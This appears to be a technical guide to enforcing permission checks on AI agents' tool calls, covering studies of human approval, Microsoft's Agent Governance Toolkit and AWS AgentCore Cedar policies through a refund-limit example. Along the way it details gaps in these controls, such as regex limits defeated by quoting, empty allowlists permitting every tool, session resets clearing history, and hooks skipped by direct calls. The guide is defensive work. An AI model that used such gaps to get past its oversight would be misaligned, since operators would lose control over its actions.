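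Smaller studies also find careless approval. In a survey of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

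The content of the prompt seems to matter a great deal. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
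|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The gain from the last step is uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for the adjusted difference runs from a drop of 19.7 percentage points to a rise of 3.8. LangChain's default description, which contains the tool's name and arguments, is closest to the second row. Developers can replace it with a function that adds the order total, earlier refunds, the worker's request and the relevant part of the ticket. The manager would then be more likely to notice that a request for 900 dollars came from the customer's text rather than the worker.

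Some approvals of actions outside the task may be deliberate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 scripted actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who reviewed every action approved 96 of 238 requests for these out-of-task actions, or 40 percent. Approval rates ranged from 88 percent for a call to the airport to confirm a flight to 21 percent for a public post about the user's travels. Many participants may have thought the airport call was useful.

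Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 133 of the 199 out-of-task actions that those rules sent back to them. An `interrupt_on` entry is also an "ask" rule, because it postpones the decision to a time when the reviewer may be busy. The shop should use `interrupt_on` only for refunds that need a manager's judgment, and have the permission check refuse any action that nobody is allowed to approve.

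## One policy layer for many frameworks: Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

The checks in the last two sections depend on LangChain's classes and hooks. If the shop's finance team builds a second agent with the OpenAI Agents SDK and its warehouse team builds a third with CrewAI, each team has to write the refund rule again for its own framework. Changing the 500-dollar limit then means editing all three copies.

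In April 2026, Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project that applies one policy to agents built with different frameworks. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes seven packages, one of which, Agent OS, checks tool calls. Agent OS accepts rules written in YAML, Rego (the policy language of Open Policy Agent, or OPA) or Cedar, another policy language. The toolkit is in public preview, and Microsoft warns that its features and APIs may change.

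Agent OS connects to each framework through an adapter, which converts the framework's tool calls into a common format and applies the decision. Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract* (2025), a version 1.0 draft specification, defines what every adapter must do.

### One format for every tool call

An adapter represents each call as a `ToolCallRequest` with five fields. The laptop refund would look like this:

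```python
ToolCallRequest(
    tool_name="process_refund",
    arguments={"order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 900},
    call_id="call_01",
    agent_id="support-agent",
    metadata={"user_id": "worker-17"},
)
```

The format has a field for the agent but none for the person behind the call, so the shop added the `user_id` above to `metadata`, which the contract provides for framework-specific extras. Without `user_id`, a check can apply the agent's limit but not the worker's. As with LangChain's runtime context, the shop's code, not the model, has to set this value.

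A check returns a `ToolCallResult`, which contains an `allowed` flag and can also hold a reason, changed arguments and an audit log entry.

### The ordered checks

The simplest kind of policy is a `GovernancePolicy` object. Here is one for the support agent:

```python
policy = GovernancePolicy(
    allowed_tools=["get_order", "process_refund"],
    blocked_patterns=[
        (r"'amount': ([5-9]\d\d|\d{4,})", PatternType.REGEX)],
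    max_tool_calls=10,
)
```

An object called `PolicyInterceptor` compares each request with this policy. A second sequence, `pre_execute_check`, belongs to the base class that all adapters extend. Microsoft specifies the order of both:

| Step | `PolicyInterceptor` | `pre_execute_check` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human approval | Cedar or OPA policy, if there is one |
| 2 | Allowed tools | Number of calls so far |
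| 3 | Blocked patterns in the arguments | Time limit |
| 4 | Number of calls so far | Blocked patterns in the input |
| 5 | | Human approval |
| 6 | | Confidence threshold |

For the 900-dollar refund, `PolicyInterceptor` finds that the policy doesn't require human approval and that `process_refund` is on the list. It then converts the arguments to text, finds a match for the pattern and blocks the call. A 300-dollar refund passes all four steps.

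The pattern enforces the limit poorly because it matches text, not numbers. If the model writes the amount as the string `"900"`, the extra quotation mark prevents a match. If the model omits the amount to refund the order in full, the pattern has nothing to match. `GovernancePolicy` has no field for a numeric limit on an argument.

Human approval is also cruder than in LangChain. A single setting covers the whole policy, and turning it on makes `PolicyInterceptor` block every call, including `get_order`. Some adapters add their own way to request human approval. The PydanticAI adapter, for example, can call an approval function with the tool's name and arguments.

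The allowlist appears only in the left column. Most of the adapters' hooks check it themselves, but a new adapter that called only `pre_execute_check` would let the agent use any tool.

An agent could also exceed its call limit, because the base class increases the count only after a tool finishes. If an agent has made nine of its ten allowed calls and then requests three at once, all three could be approved before the count changes.

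### Adding the refund rule to the chain

Developers can write their own check as an interceptor, which is any object with an `intercept` method that takes a request and returns a result. This one applies the refund rule properly:

```python
class RefundLimit:
    def intercept(self, request):
        if request.tool_name != "process_refund":
            return ToolCallResult(allowed=True)
        refund = RefundArgs.model_validate(request.arguments)
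        order = orders.get(refund.order_id)
        amount = refund.amount or order.total
        limit = min(user_limit(request.metadata["user_id"]),
                    agent_limit(request.agent_id))
        if order.refunded + amount >= limit:
            return ToolCallResult(allowed=False,
                                  reason="This refund needs a manager.")
        return ToolCallResult(allowed=True)

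checks = CompositeInterceptor().add(policy_check).add(RefundLimit())
```

`CompositeInterceptor` runs the interceptors in the order the developer added them and stops at the first refusal. If all of them allow the call, it returns a new result that contains only `allowed=True`. Read literally, the code discards any changed arguments. If an interceptor reduced the refund from 900 dollars to 450 and allowed it, the chain would approve the call without passing on the reduction, and the tool could pay 900. It is safer to use interceptors only to allow or refuse calls. A chain with no interceptors would allow every call.

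Microsoft states that the same interceptor works with every adapter, which is the main attraction for a company that uses three frameworks. But the contract's descriptions of each hook mention allowlists, patterns and Cedar or OPA policies, not custom interceptors. Each team should therefore send a 900-dollar refund through its own framework to check that `RefundLimit` runs.

### A pinned copy of the policy

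When a session starts, the adapter makes a complete copy of the policy and uses that copy until the session ends. This prevents an attacker, or a bug, from loosening the rules during the session.

An agent working from the copy also misses changes that tighten the rules. If the shop discovers a fraud at noon and removes `process_refund` from the policy, an agent that started at 11:58 can still issue refunds. GitLab Duo's open chats had the same weakness. The default time limit of 300 seconds should keep the delay before a change takes effect short, if it runs from the start of the session, but raising it for longer tasks also lengthens the delay. `RefundLimit` avoids the delay for the worker's refund limit by looking up that limit on each call.

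The base class stores sessions by agent ID, so if two workers use `support-agent` at the same time, the later session replaces the earlier one in that store. Giving each session its own ID avoids this, but `agent_limit` would then need a way to map those IDs back to the agent.

### A hash that ties the name to the code

An allowlist that includes `process_refund` approves any code with that name, including the courier's tool for refunding shipping charges. The toolkit's `ContentHashInterceptor` adds a check on the code itself. The shop registers a SHA-256 hash (a short fingerprint) of each approved tool's source code. On each call, the interceptor compares the hash registered under the tool's name with the `content_hash` value in the request's metadata and refuses the call if they differ.

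In strict mode, which is the default, the interceptor also refuses tools with no registered hash, so a tool added at run time can't run until somebody registers it. Outside strict mode, the interceptor allows unregistered tools and logs a warning.

The comparison is useful only if the adapter calculates the hash in the request from the function that is about to run. An adapter that copied the registered value into the request would always produce a match. Microsoft recommends that adapters supply the hash but doesn't require them to.

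A source hash can also miss changes to what a tool does. If `process_refund` calls `issue_refund` in another module, a change to `issue_refund` doesn't change the hash of `process_refund`. For a tool on somebody else's MCP server, the shop usually has only the tool's definition to hash, so the server's owner can change the code without changing the hash.

The hash check also conflicts with tool wrappers. If the shop registers the payment company's original function and then wraps it in a permission check, the hashes differ and the interceptor refuses the call. The developers have to register the wrapped version instead, and do so again after each release that changes it.

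### Why Microsoft moved away from wrapped proxies

The toolkit's adapters originally worked by calling `wrap(agent)`, which returned a governed version of the agent. They used proxies, objects that stand in for the real ones, or replaced methods on the framework's own objects at runtime. The LangChain adapter replaced each tool's `_run` and `_arun`. The CrewAI adapter intercepted `kickoff()`, the method that starts a group of agents, and the PydanticAI adapter wrapped `run` and `run_sync`.

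Microsoft has deprecated these methods in favor of the hooks that each framework provides. The old methods must keep working for at least two minor releases and log a warning on each use. In its release announcement, Microsoft argues that people tend not to adopt optional security, so it built its checks into the path that actions take instead of offering an optional wrapper.

There are also practical reasons to prefer a native hook. A check added by replacing a framework method stops working if the framework's next version calls a different method. A proxy around `run` and `run_sync` covers an agent only if the application starts it through one of those two methods. Code can also bypass the proxy by using the original agent, which remains in memory. With a native hook, the framework's developers are responsible for calling the check at the right moment.

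The change removes some protections that the old LangChain adapter provided, and the contract doesn't discuss this loss. The adapter also scanned what the agent wrote to memory and limited how deeply agents could delegate to sub-agents, whereas the new middleware covers only tool calls and model calls. Because the adapter changed the tool object itself, its check ran even when other code called the tool directly. The `wrap_tool_call` hook misses those direct calls.

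OpenAI's Assistants API still uses a proxy, the only method that the contract lists for it.

### Eight hooks compared

The table compares the hooks as Microsoft describes them. The frameworks have their own release schedules, so developers should confirm the details in the version they use.

| Framework | Hook | What the check receives | Can it act before the tool runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | `wrap_tool_call` | Tool name and arguments | Yes |
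| CrewAI | `before_tool_call` | Tool name and arguments | Yes |
| AutoGen | `on_send` | Direct messages between agents, including tool calls | Yes, by dropping the message |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | `on_tool_start` | Tool name | Yes |
| Google Agent Development Kit (ADK) | `before_tool_callback` | Tool name and arguments | Yes |
| Semantic Kernel | Function filter | Each function call, before and after | Yes |
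| PydanticAI | Capability | Tool name and arguments | Yes |
| smolagents | Step callback | The tool calls and outputs of a finished step | No |

The callback in Hugging Face's smolagents runs after each step, so it detects the 900-dollar refund only after the shop has paid it. It can still report the payment and might prevent the next one. The deprecated `wrap` method replaced each tool's `forward` method, which does the tool's work, so it could block a call before it ran. A team that follows the deprecation warning would replace a check that can stop a refund with one that runs too late. The shop should put the refund check inside the tool or, better, in the refund service.

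**OpenAI Agents SDK.** The adapter's hook checks only the tool's name against the lists of allowed and blocked tools. Workers need `process_refund` for small refunds, so the hook has to allow it for any amount. A separate function in the toolkit, `create_tool_guard`, wraps a tool and also scans its arguments for blocked patterns. The finance team would need a wrapper like this even with the native hook in place.

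**AutoGen.** When the adapter refuses a call, it drops the message without replying. The payment doesn't happen, but the agent gets no explanation to pass on to the worker. In LangChain, by contrast, a hook can return a refusal to the model. The AutoGen adapter needs to import AutoGen's `FunctionCall` type to recognize tool calls. If the import fails, the adapter scans only message text and doesn't check tool names or arguments.

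The CrewAI hooks apply to every crew, or group of agents, in the same process, so a new crew gets the checks automatically. But if the warehouse crew and a refund crew share a process, they share one policy, which has to allow everything that either of them needs. Running the crews in separate processes lets each have a narrower policy. The plugin for Google's kit avoids this problem because it belongs to one runner, the object that executes an agent.

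Microsoft's example for Semantic Kernel registers the filter twice, under `function_invocation` and `auto_function_invocation`, but the contract's summary of hooks lists only `function_invocation`. A developer who follows the summary could leave one kind of call unchecked.

### Closed on errors, open by default

The toolkit fails closed when a check breaks. If a Cedar or OPA policy raises an error, the adapter catches it and denies the call. The contract also requires a denial when `PolicyInterceptor` raises an exception.

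But it is permissive when a developer leaves something out. An empty `allowed_tools` list, which is the default, permits every tool. If the developer supplies no Cedar or OPA policy, the base class treats that check as passed. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, a policy evaluator with no policies loaded allows every action.

The empty list is dangerous when code builds it. Suppose the shop computes each person's list from the permission table, and a trainee on her first day has no permissions yet:

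```python
tools = [t for t in ALL_TOOLS if has_permission(trainee, t)]   # []
policy = GovernancePolicy(allowed_tools=tools)                 # every tool
```

The trainee's agent can now issue refunds, while a worker's agent allowed only `get_order` cannot. The toolkit's built-in test for contradictory settings doesn't cover this case. Another method, `is_stricter_than`, counts fewer allowed tools as stricter, so a literal implementation could rate the empty list as the strictest. The shop can prevent this mistake by setting `max_tool_calls` to 0 whenever the list is empty. The check then refuses the first call because the call count of zero already equals the maximum.

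Missing policies are harder to notice. Microsoft describes a developer who imports Agent OS and connects it to an agent framework but forgets to load the policy files. The dashboard shows the agent as "governed", yet no rules apply to it. Microsoft credits the security firm Periculo with identifying this risk in an external red-team analysis. The dashboard reflects whether the software is installed, and a coverage test that only checks for the middleware would also fail to detect the missing policies.

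To prevent this, Microsoft recommends strict mode, which denies every action that no rule allows. Two commands, `agt audit` and `agt doctor`, report which policies are loaded and whether the components started properly. Microsoft also plans a startup warning and a dashboard that shows whether rules are in force. The shop can get much of the same protection by adding a startup test to the agent's application. The test would submit a forbidden call, such as a 900-dollar refund for a worker, to the policy engine and abort startup if the engine allows it. It should request a decision without running the tool.

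Strict mode would be a better default, even though it would make the first hour with the toolkit more frustrating. Microsoft itself advises developers in its announcement to make security the default rather than an add-on.

### The published latencies

Microsoft advertises a policy check that takes less than 0.1 milliseconds in 99 percent of cases. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) gives details from tests on a Windows computer with an Intel Core i7 processor:

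| What ran | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Action without checks | 0.0005 ms | 0.0007 ms |
| Action with the policy check | 0.0086 ms | 0.0321 ms |
| Action with policy, trust score, privilege check and audit log | 0.0690 ms | 0.4160 ms |

The audit log accounts for about two thirds of the median time in the last row, because the toolkit links log entries with hashes to make tampering detectable. The number of rules has less effect on the time. In a separate measurement, the median policy check took 0.0054 milliseconds with one rule and 0.0193 with 100.

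These tests ran in a single process with no network traffic or other input and output, and the unchecked action only built a small data structure in memory. The results therefore exclude the order lookup in `RefundLimit`, any call to a separate policy server and the wait for a manager. Microsoft estimates 5 to 50 milliseconds for each governed exchange between agents on different machines, mainly for the network and signature checks. It also gives 0.1 milliseconds as the full overhead for one agent in one process. That figure fits the policy check alone, but the full set of checks took longer at the 99th percentile.

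Even the slower figures are small compared with the time a language model call takes, which Microsoft puts at 200 to 2,000 milliseconds, so speed is not a good reason to leave out the check.

### The violation rates

Microsoft also reports that in an internal red-team test, safety instructions in the prompt failed to prevent 26.67 percent of policy violations. *Benchmark*, a README for the project's test code, gives the same figure for prompts alone and 0.00 percent for the project's own enforcement.

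The test used 60 prompts. Fifteen were direct requests for forbidden actions, such as deleting a database table. Another 15 tried to override the agent's instructions, and 15 more used false authority or invented emergencies. The remaining 15 were legitimate requests. The baseline allowed 12 of the 45 forbidden actions (26.67 percent), and the enforced version allowed none. Neither version blocked a legitimate request.

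The baseline was probably not a real language model. The README describes it as an agent that "simulates an LLM with a safety prompt" and gives its average response time as 0.02 milliseconds, at least 10,000 times faster than the model calls in Microsoft's estimate. The baseline's stated catch rates are also inconsistent with the reported number of misses. If it caught about 80 percent of the direct requests and 30 percent of the attempts to override instructions, it missed about 13 prompts in those two groups, more than the 12 reported for all three. The 26.67 percent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often current models break their instructions.

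The 0.00 percent figure is more believable but less informative. The enforced version could only run `SELECT` queries and read files in one directory, so it blocked every request to change or delete something, however the request was worded. That is an advantage of a check outside the model. But the shop's agent must be able to pay refunds, and none of the README's categories covers a harmful use of an allowed action, such as a planted request for a 450-dollar refund.

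### Sequences, credentials and outcomes

The toolkit decides on each call separately, so it can allow calls that are harmful in combination. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that may read a database and send Slack messages, and so can post the customer list in a public channel. Microsoft suggests capping the number of calls and scanning arguments for personal data. A cap limits the damage, but this leak takes only two calls. `RefundLimit` catches split refunds because it reads earlier refunds from the shop's database. Policies that evaluate whole sequences are on Microsoft's roadmap, and later research systems address this problem directly.

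The toolkit also doesn't track which credentials an agent holds. Suppose the support agent receives a refund token for one ticket and still has it in its process when it moves on to a ticket that only needs a summary. The policy can block `process_refund` during the second task, but an attacker who controls the process, or code run through one of the agent's tools, could send the token straight to the refund service without a `process_refund` call for the toolkit to check. Microsoft recommends short-lived credentials from an external secret manager. A token that covers one order and expires after a minute would limit what an attacker could do with it.

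Finally, the audit log records what the agent tried to do and whether the policy allowed it, but not what happened afterward. If the refund service accepts the laptop refund and the bank later rejects it, the log still lists an allowed action. Microsoft claimed in its April announcement that the logs also contain execution outcomes, which contradicts the page on limitations. The shop shouldn't rely on the log to confirm that a customer got her money. If the refund service stores the `call_id` with each payment, an auditor can match payments to log entries.

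### A portable policy file

In June 2026, Microsoft introduced the Agent Control Specification (ACS), the toolkit's new policy layer. Microsoft argued that native hooks put checks in the right places, but organizations still have to rewrite the same policy for every framework, and security teams have no single place to write or audit the rules. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* places ACS in version 5.0 of the toolkit, which is still in public preview.

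ACS defines eight points at which an application can request a decision, from the agent's startup to its shutdown. A file called a manifest connects each point to a policy. For the refund, the central part could look like this, following Microsoft's example of an email agent:

```yaml
intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:
    policy: { id: refund_policy }
    tool_name_from: "$.tool_call.name"
    policy_target_kind: tool_args
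    policy_target: "$.tool_call.args"
```

The `tool_name_from` line specifies where to find the action name. According to *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the documentation for the Rust package, only the points before and after a tool call accept this setting. The policy can be written in Rego or Cedar, so it can compare numbers, which `GovernancePolicy` could not.

The application sends ACS a snapshot of everything the policy needs:

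```python
result = await control.evaluate_intervention_point(
    InterventionPoint.PRE_TOOL_CALL,
    {"tool_call": {"id": "call_01", "name": "process_refund",
                   "args": {"order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 900}},
     "actor": {"user": "worker-17", "limit": 500},
     "order": {"total": 900, "refunded": 0}},
)
```

The policy can now use the worker's identity and limit, which had no dedicated fields in the older request format. It can return `allow`, `warn`, `deny` or `escalate`, so the shop could send the 900-dollar refund to a manager instead of refusing it. The toolkit's version also has a `transform` verdict for changing a call. Microsoft provides the same engine for Python, Node.js, .NET and Rust, and tests that the .NET and Rust versions return the same result for the same snapshot.

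ACS keeps no memory between decisions, so each decision depends on what the snapshot contains. If the warehouse team's application leaves earlier refunds out of the snapshot, it will allow two refunds of 450 dollars, while the support team's application refuses the second. The three teams would share a policy file but still need the same tested code for building the snapshot.

The application also has to request the decision from ACS and enforce it. If an agent calls the refund service without consulting ACS, the refund still goes through unless the service has its own check. To prevent this, the shop can put the enforcement point in a separate service and give only that service the credentials to pay refunds.

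## Checks at a gateway: Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and Cedar

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a group of Amazon Web Services (AWS) services for running AI agents. Agents connect to one of them, AgentCore Gateway, as they would to an MCP server. The gateway, which AWS operates, forwards their tool calls to web APIs, other MCP servers or Lambda functions (code that AWS runs on demand). Policy in AgentCore checks each tool call before the gateway forwards it. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the feature left preview on March 3, 2026, and works outside the agent's code. The shop's three teams could therefore keep their three frameworks and share one refund rule.

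### From the tool call to a Cedar request

Developers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, and store them in a policy engine attached to the gateway. Suppose the worker's agent sends the gateway her token and this call:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "RefundTarget___process_refund",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 900 }
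  }
}
```

The gateway validates the token and translates the call into a Cedar request, following the steps in AWS's *Policy Overview*:

| Part of the request | Where it comes from | Value for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The token's `sub` claim | `AgentCore::OAuthUser::"worker-17"` |
| Tags on the principal | The token's claims | `role` is `support` |
| Action | The tool name | `AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund"` |
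| Resource | The gateway that received the call | `AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"` |
| Context | The arguments | `order_id` is `A-1042`, `amount` is 900 |

An Amazon Resource Name (ARN) is the unique identifier AWS gives each resource. The action name starts with the target's name. The target is the backend that the developers registered with the gateway. A courier's tool that is also called `process_refund` belongs to a different target, so it has a different action name.

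The principal is whoever the token identifies. In AWS's example, the token has the username `refund-agent`, so the limit applies to the agent, no matter who gave the instruction. Setting a limit for each person requires a token that identifies that person, as with the HTTP service. AWS's examples use simple claims such as `username` and `role`, so a shop that relies on a nested `act` claim to identify the agent should test whether its policies can read that claim.

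### A policy for 300, 500 and 900 dollars

This policy lets support workers issue refunds of less than 500 dollars:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
)
when {
  context.input has amount && context.input.amount < 500 &&
  principal.hasTag("role") && principal.getTag("role") == "support"
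};
```

- For 300 dollars, every condition is true. The policy matches and the engine allows the call.
- For 500 dollars, `500 < 500` is false. No policy permits the call, so the engine denies it.
- For 900 dollars, the comparison is false again and the engine denies the call.

These are the right results for the shop. As of April 2026, AWS's own example in *Understanding Cedar policies* gave the requirement as "$500 or less", but its code tested `amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly 500 dollars. The code would need `<=` to match the requirement. AWS's guide to writing policies in plain English describes a similar rule as "less than $500", which agrees with the code. AWS's newer tutorial, *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, sets a limit of 1,000 dollars and tests it with 500 and 2,000, so its tests wouldn't catch a mistake at the boundary.

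Cedar has no floating-point numbers, and AWS's sample refund tool takes whole dollars. A shop whose refunds include cents could send the amount in cents and compare it with 50,000 ($500).

Cedar denies a call if any `forbid` policy matches it. If none does, Cedar allows the call when at least one `permit` policy matches and denies it otherwise. The order of the policies doesn't affect the decision.

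The shop could also write the limit as a `forbid` policy on top of a general permission. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a repost of an article by AWS staff, presents this design first. One policy permits every authenticated user to call any tool on the gateway, and a second forbids one tool for one group. For the refund, the second policy would forbid calls with `context.input has amount && context.input.amount >= 500`. This gives the same results for 300, 500 and 900 dollars. But if the agent leaves out the amount to refund the order in full, the `forbid` policy doesn't match, and the general permission lets the payment through. The general permission also covers every tool added later, such as `process_payout`. Narrow `permit` policies avoid both problems.

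`forbid` policies are better for emergencies. If the shop discovers a fraud, one unconditional `forbid` on `process_refund` stops every refund through the gateway, whatever the other policies permit. The shop should prepare this policy in advance. AWS's sample policy for shutting down all tools uses a wildcard resource instead of naming a gateway, and according to the tutorial, AWS rejects such policies.

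### Two settings called LOG_ONLY

AWS lets developers test rules on real traffic before enforcing them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two settings for this, each with a `LOG_ONLY` option. The first applies to the connection between the engine and the gateway. In `ENFORCE` mode the gateway acts on the engine's decisions, and in `LOG_ONLY` mode it records them and lets every call through. The second applies to a single policy. The engine counts an `ACTIVE` policy toward its decision, but only reports the result of evaluating a `LOG_ONLY` policy.

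If the refund policy above is the only one in the engine, the settings combine like this:

| Gateway setting | Policy setting | 300-dollar refund | 900-dollar refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ENFORCE` | `ACTIVE` | Allowed | Refused |
| `ENFORCE` | `LOG_ONLY` | Refused | Refused |
| `LOG_ONLY` | Either | Allowed | Allowed |

In the second row, the shop's only permission no longer applies, so default deny blocks every refund. In the third row, the shop pays the 900 dollars even though the policy is active.

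The `LogOnlyDecisionFlips` metric counts the requests on which a `LOG_ONLY` policy would have changed the decision. If the count stays at zero, AWS treats that as evidence that activating the policy won't block current traffic. A zero count is only weak evidence that the policy works, because a new `forbid` on large refunds would also produce zero if nobody requested a large refund during the test. The shop should therefore send a few large refund requests itself, using a test order.

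The shop can also use the per-policy setting for the emergency shutdown, by keeping its `forbid` policy in the engine as `LOG_ONLY` and activating it when needed. The change takes a few seconds to apply.

### Why a listed tool can refuse a call

When an agent asks the gateway for its tools, the engine has the principal, the possible actions and the gateway, but no arguments, so it can't evaluate a condition such as `amount < 500`. According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the gateway lists a tool if the policies would permit this principal to call it in at least some circumstances.

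The worker's agent therefore sees `process_refund` on its list, because a 300-dollar refund would be allowed. When the agent requests a 900-dollar refund, the engine evaluates the policies again, this time with the arguments, and denies the request. A trainee whose role has no refund permission doesn't get the tool on the list. An unconditional `forbid` also hides a tool, but a `forbid` that depends on the amount leaves it visible.

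The gateway applies the same policies to tool calls, unlike LangChain's filter, which applies only to the tool list. If a trainee's agent calls the hidden tool anyway, the gateway refuses the call.

Besides tools, an MCP server can provide prompts, which are reusable message templates, and resources, which are data such as files or records. The policies don't cover prompts or resources, and the gateway always allows requests for them in either evaluation mode. If the shop's order system published order records as resources, a trainee without permission for `get_order` could still read them through the gateway. To prevent this, the shop would have to offer the records only through tools or check access in the server.

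### What a denial looks like

For the 900-dollar refund, the gateway returns a response in this form:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": "call_01",
  "result": {
    "isError": true,
    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "AuthorizeActionException - Tool Execution Denied: ..."
    }]
  }
}
```

According to the rest of the text, no policy applies and the engine denied the request by default. It doesn't mention the amount or the manager, so the model has to guess why the refund failed. The shop can put the approval rule in the tool's description so the agent gives the worker the right explanation.

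The denial is a JSON-RPC `result` with `isError` inside it, not a JSON-RPC `error`. A monitoring system that counts only HTTP errors could miss it. According to HKU SPACE's repost, a call denied by a policy returns a "403", but this doesn't match the response format in AWS's reference.

A test helper function in AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* has a related mistake. It checks for `isError` at the top level of the response. A denial in the format above doesn't have that field there, so the function would record the call as allowed. A test suite with only refunds that should be permitted would then pass even if the gateway refused all of them.

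Broken policy checks produce similar responses. *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine* (Jinno, 2025) describes attaching an engine to an existing gateway during the preview. The request for the tool list returned HTTP status 200 with `isError` set to true and a message starting with `InternalServerException`. A second gateway, which had the right permissions but no policies, returned an empty list and no error. The ordinary logs didn't show the cause of the exception, but tracing showed that the first gateway lacked permission to access the engine.

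A monitor can separate these cases by reading the response body:

```python
def outcome(response):
    body = response.json()
    if response.status_code != 200 or "error" in body:
        return "request failed"
    result = body["result"]
    if not result.get("isError"):
        return "completed"
    text = result["content"][0].get("text", "")
    if text.startswith("AuthorizeActionException"):
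        return "denied by policy"
    if text.startswith("InternalServerException"):
        return "internal error"
    return "tool error"
```

The function compares only the start of the message because AWS has changed the rest. During the preview, Jinno's denial messages gave "no determining policies" as the reason, but the current reference uses different wording.

A rise in policy denials may mean that the model is proposing larger refunds, a planted instruction is influencing it, or somebody has changed a policy. Internal errors need a different response, because they can mean that the gateway isn't evaluating the policies at all.

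### Underscores and missing role permissions

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about how to write an action name. AWS explicitly requires three underscores between the target and the tool, as in `RefundTarget___process_refund`, and the current tutorial uses three. *Policy Overview*, *Understanding Cedar policies* and an example in AWS's reference for its Python deployment library use two. The test calls on the page that states the rule also use two, and they name the target `RefundTool`, although the page's policy names it `RefundTarget`.

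The shop needs to test a permitted refund as well as a forbidden one. In those test calls, the gateway should allow 450 dollars and refuse 750. With a name that no policy permits, it would refuse both, so the 750-dollar test would appear to succeed even though the refusal was due to the name rather than the amount.

AWS catches some naming mistakes when somebody creates or updates a policy, because it checks the policy's actions against the gateway. Copying the name from the gateway's tool list is safest. Renaming the target also changes the action name, so the shop has to update its policies at the same time, especially any `forbid` policy.

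The gateway also needs its own permissions. It runs under an execution role, an AWS identity that determines which other AWS services it may use. AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* lists three permissions the role needs: one to evaluate a call, one to work out the tool list and one to read the engine's configuration. Without them, the gateway returns an internal error or denies every call, even those a policy permits. AWS's command-line tool doesn't add these permissions to the role it creates, so developers have to add them by hand. The tutorial uses that tool but omits this step.

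Denying every refund is inconvenient but safe. The `LOG_ONLY` case is more dangerous because a missing permission to read the configuration causes failures with no proper error message. The shop could test its policies for a week, find no refusals in the log and conclude that the rules are harmless, even though no policy had run. It would discover the problem only after switching to `ENFORCE`. The developers should check that the log contains a decision for each call before they rely on the test.

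### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Cedar evaluates each request separately. As InfoQ (2026) points out, it gives the same answer to the same request regardless of what happened before, so two $450 refunds on one order both pass. To address this, AWS created Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier calls. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. Rules that use the new conditions, called temporal policies, can require an earlier event, count events or add up their values.

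A temporal policy could handle the manager's approval. This one adapts a share-trading example from AWS's *Temporal policies*:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___get_approval"::response{
      eventResource:   resource,
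      input.order_id:  context.input.order_id,
      input.amount:    context.input.amount,
      output.approved: true
    }
};
```

The agent first calls `get_approval`, a tool that looks up the manager's decision in the shop's records. If the tool returns `approved: true` for this order and this amount, the policy permits the 900-dollar refund for the next hour. The worker's agent has to make the lookup itself, because the gateway keeps a separate history for each authenticated caller and wouldn't count a call that the manager makes under her own name. The policy would also permit the same refund again within the hour, so the refund service has to mark each approval as used to prevent a repeat.

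The gateway groups calls into a session by an identifier that the application sends in a header, `x-amzn-bedrock-agentcore-policy-session-id`. If the engine contains a temporal policy, the gateway rejects any request without an identifier. But the application chooses the identifier, and a new one starts an empty history. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* recommends a new session for each conversation. If the shop follows that advice and caps the total of a worker's refunds, she can reset the total by opening another chat. A fixed identifier for each worker is stricter, but a condition can look back at most 24 hours, so it would miss a second refund two days later. The refund service's own check on earlier refunds isn't affected by new sessions or the 24-hour limit.

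A new session can also leave the engine without a record of information that the model still has. In one of AWS's examples, a health care agent that has read a patient's chart may not call an outside service for the rest of the session. If the application changes the session identifier mid-conversation, the chart stays in the model's context, but the engine has no record that the agent read it. AWS forces such a change when an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy. Open sessions become invalid, and the next request fails with an HTTP 409 error. AWS's remedy is to start a new session and resend the request, but for a rule about sensitive data, the application should also start a new conversation.

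Several smaller details affect whether these rules work:

- A rule that counts an action includes the current request, so a limit written as "fewer than three" allows only two refunds.
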